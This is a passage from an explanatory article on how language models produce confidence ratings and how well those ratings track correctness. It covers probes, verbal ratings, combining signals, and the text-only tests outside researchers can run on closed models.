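| Probe | Any pattern in the activations that predicted correctness in training | Activations, and training questions with known answers | Errors on unfamiliar tasks, and firm falsehoods if it relies on recall strength |
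| Verbal rating | An assessment formed mainly after the answer, which the model then turns into words or a number | Text only | Errors in answers the model is ready to stand by, and most errors if nearly all ratings are high |

Combining the signals helps, as in the example of the 30 errors, only if they fail on different answers. Token probability and a probe trained on trivia may both depend largely on recall strength, in which case the second signal adds little. Disagreement between the signals can be informative, and Zhang and colleagues recommend extra checks when a model gives a high confidence rating to an answer to which it assigned a low probability. Even when both signals are high, the model may have firmly learned a falsehood, so checking the answer against an outside source is safer than asking the model again.

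Knowing the circuit is hardly necessary for lowering a model's confidence ratings. It is more useful for predicting which errors a confidence signal will miss and for judging whether a second signal is independent of the first.

### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Outside researchers can't probe, patch or ablate a model if its developer keeps the weights and activations private. Some developers don't provide token probabilities either. Liu and colleagues could get none from Gemini 2.0 Flash, but they compute their agreement score from repeated samples alone, so it works on any model that returns text. But agreement, like recall strength, is also high when a model repeats the same falsehood.

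Text-only experiments can still rule out some explanations. A researcher can put a different answer in the prompt and ask for a rating, as Zhao and colleagues did with an open model. If the rating stays the same when the answer is absurd, the model isn't assessing the answer it was given. Comparing ratings within one topic can show whether they reflect more than the model's usual accuracy on that topic. The abstention experiments on GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 3 are also text-only tests, since they compare a model's stated confidence with its later behavior.

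These tests can't establish whether the answer and the rating share components, since two networks with different circuits can produce the same text. A model's developers can run the necessary interventions themselves, as Anthropic did for refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither model in the abstention experiments is among the strongest now available, so the gap between ratings and correctness may be larger or smaller in current models.

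Users of a closed model can measure how well its confidence ratings work without knowing the mechanism behind them. Zhang and colleagues advise checking the ratings on held-out examples of the same task. They advise against using the ratings to decide when to abstain if they cluster near the top of the scale or shift with the wording of the prompt. In a small test with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, weighting 16 sampled answers by their ratings gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for a simple majority vote. The majority vote used a prompt that didn't ask for a rating, so the change of prompt may account for part of the gain.

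Such a check should include questions that the model gets wrong in the same way every time. An average over all errors can look good because the model gives its guesses low confidence ratings, even if it still rates firmly learned falsehoods at 95%.
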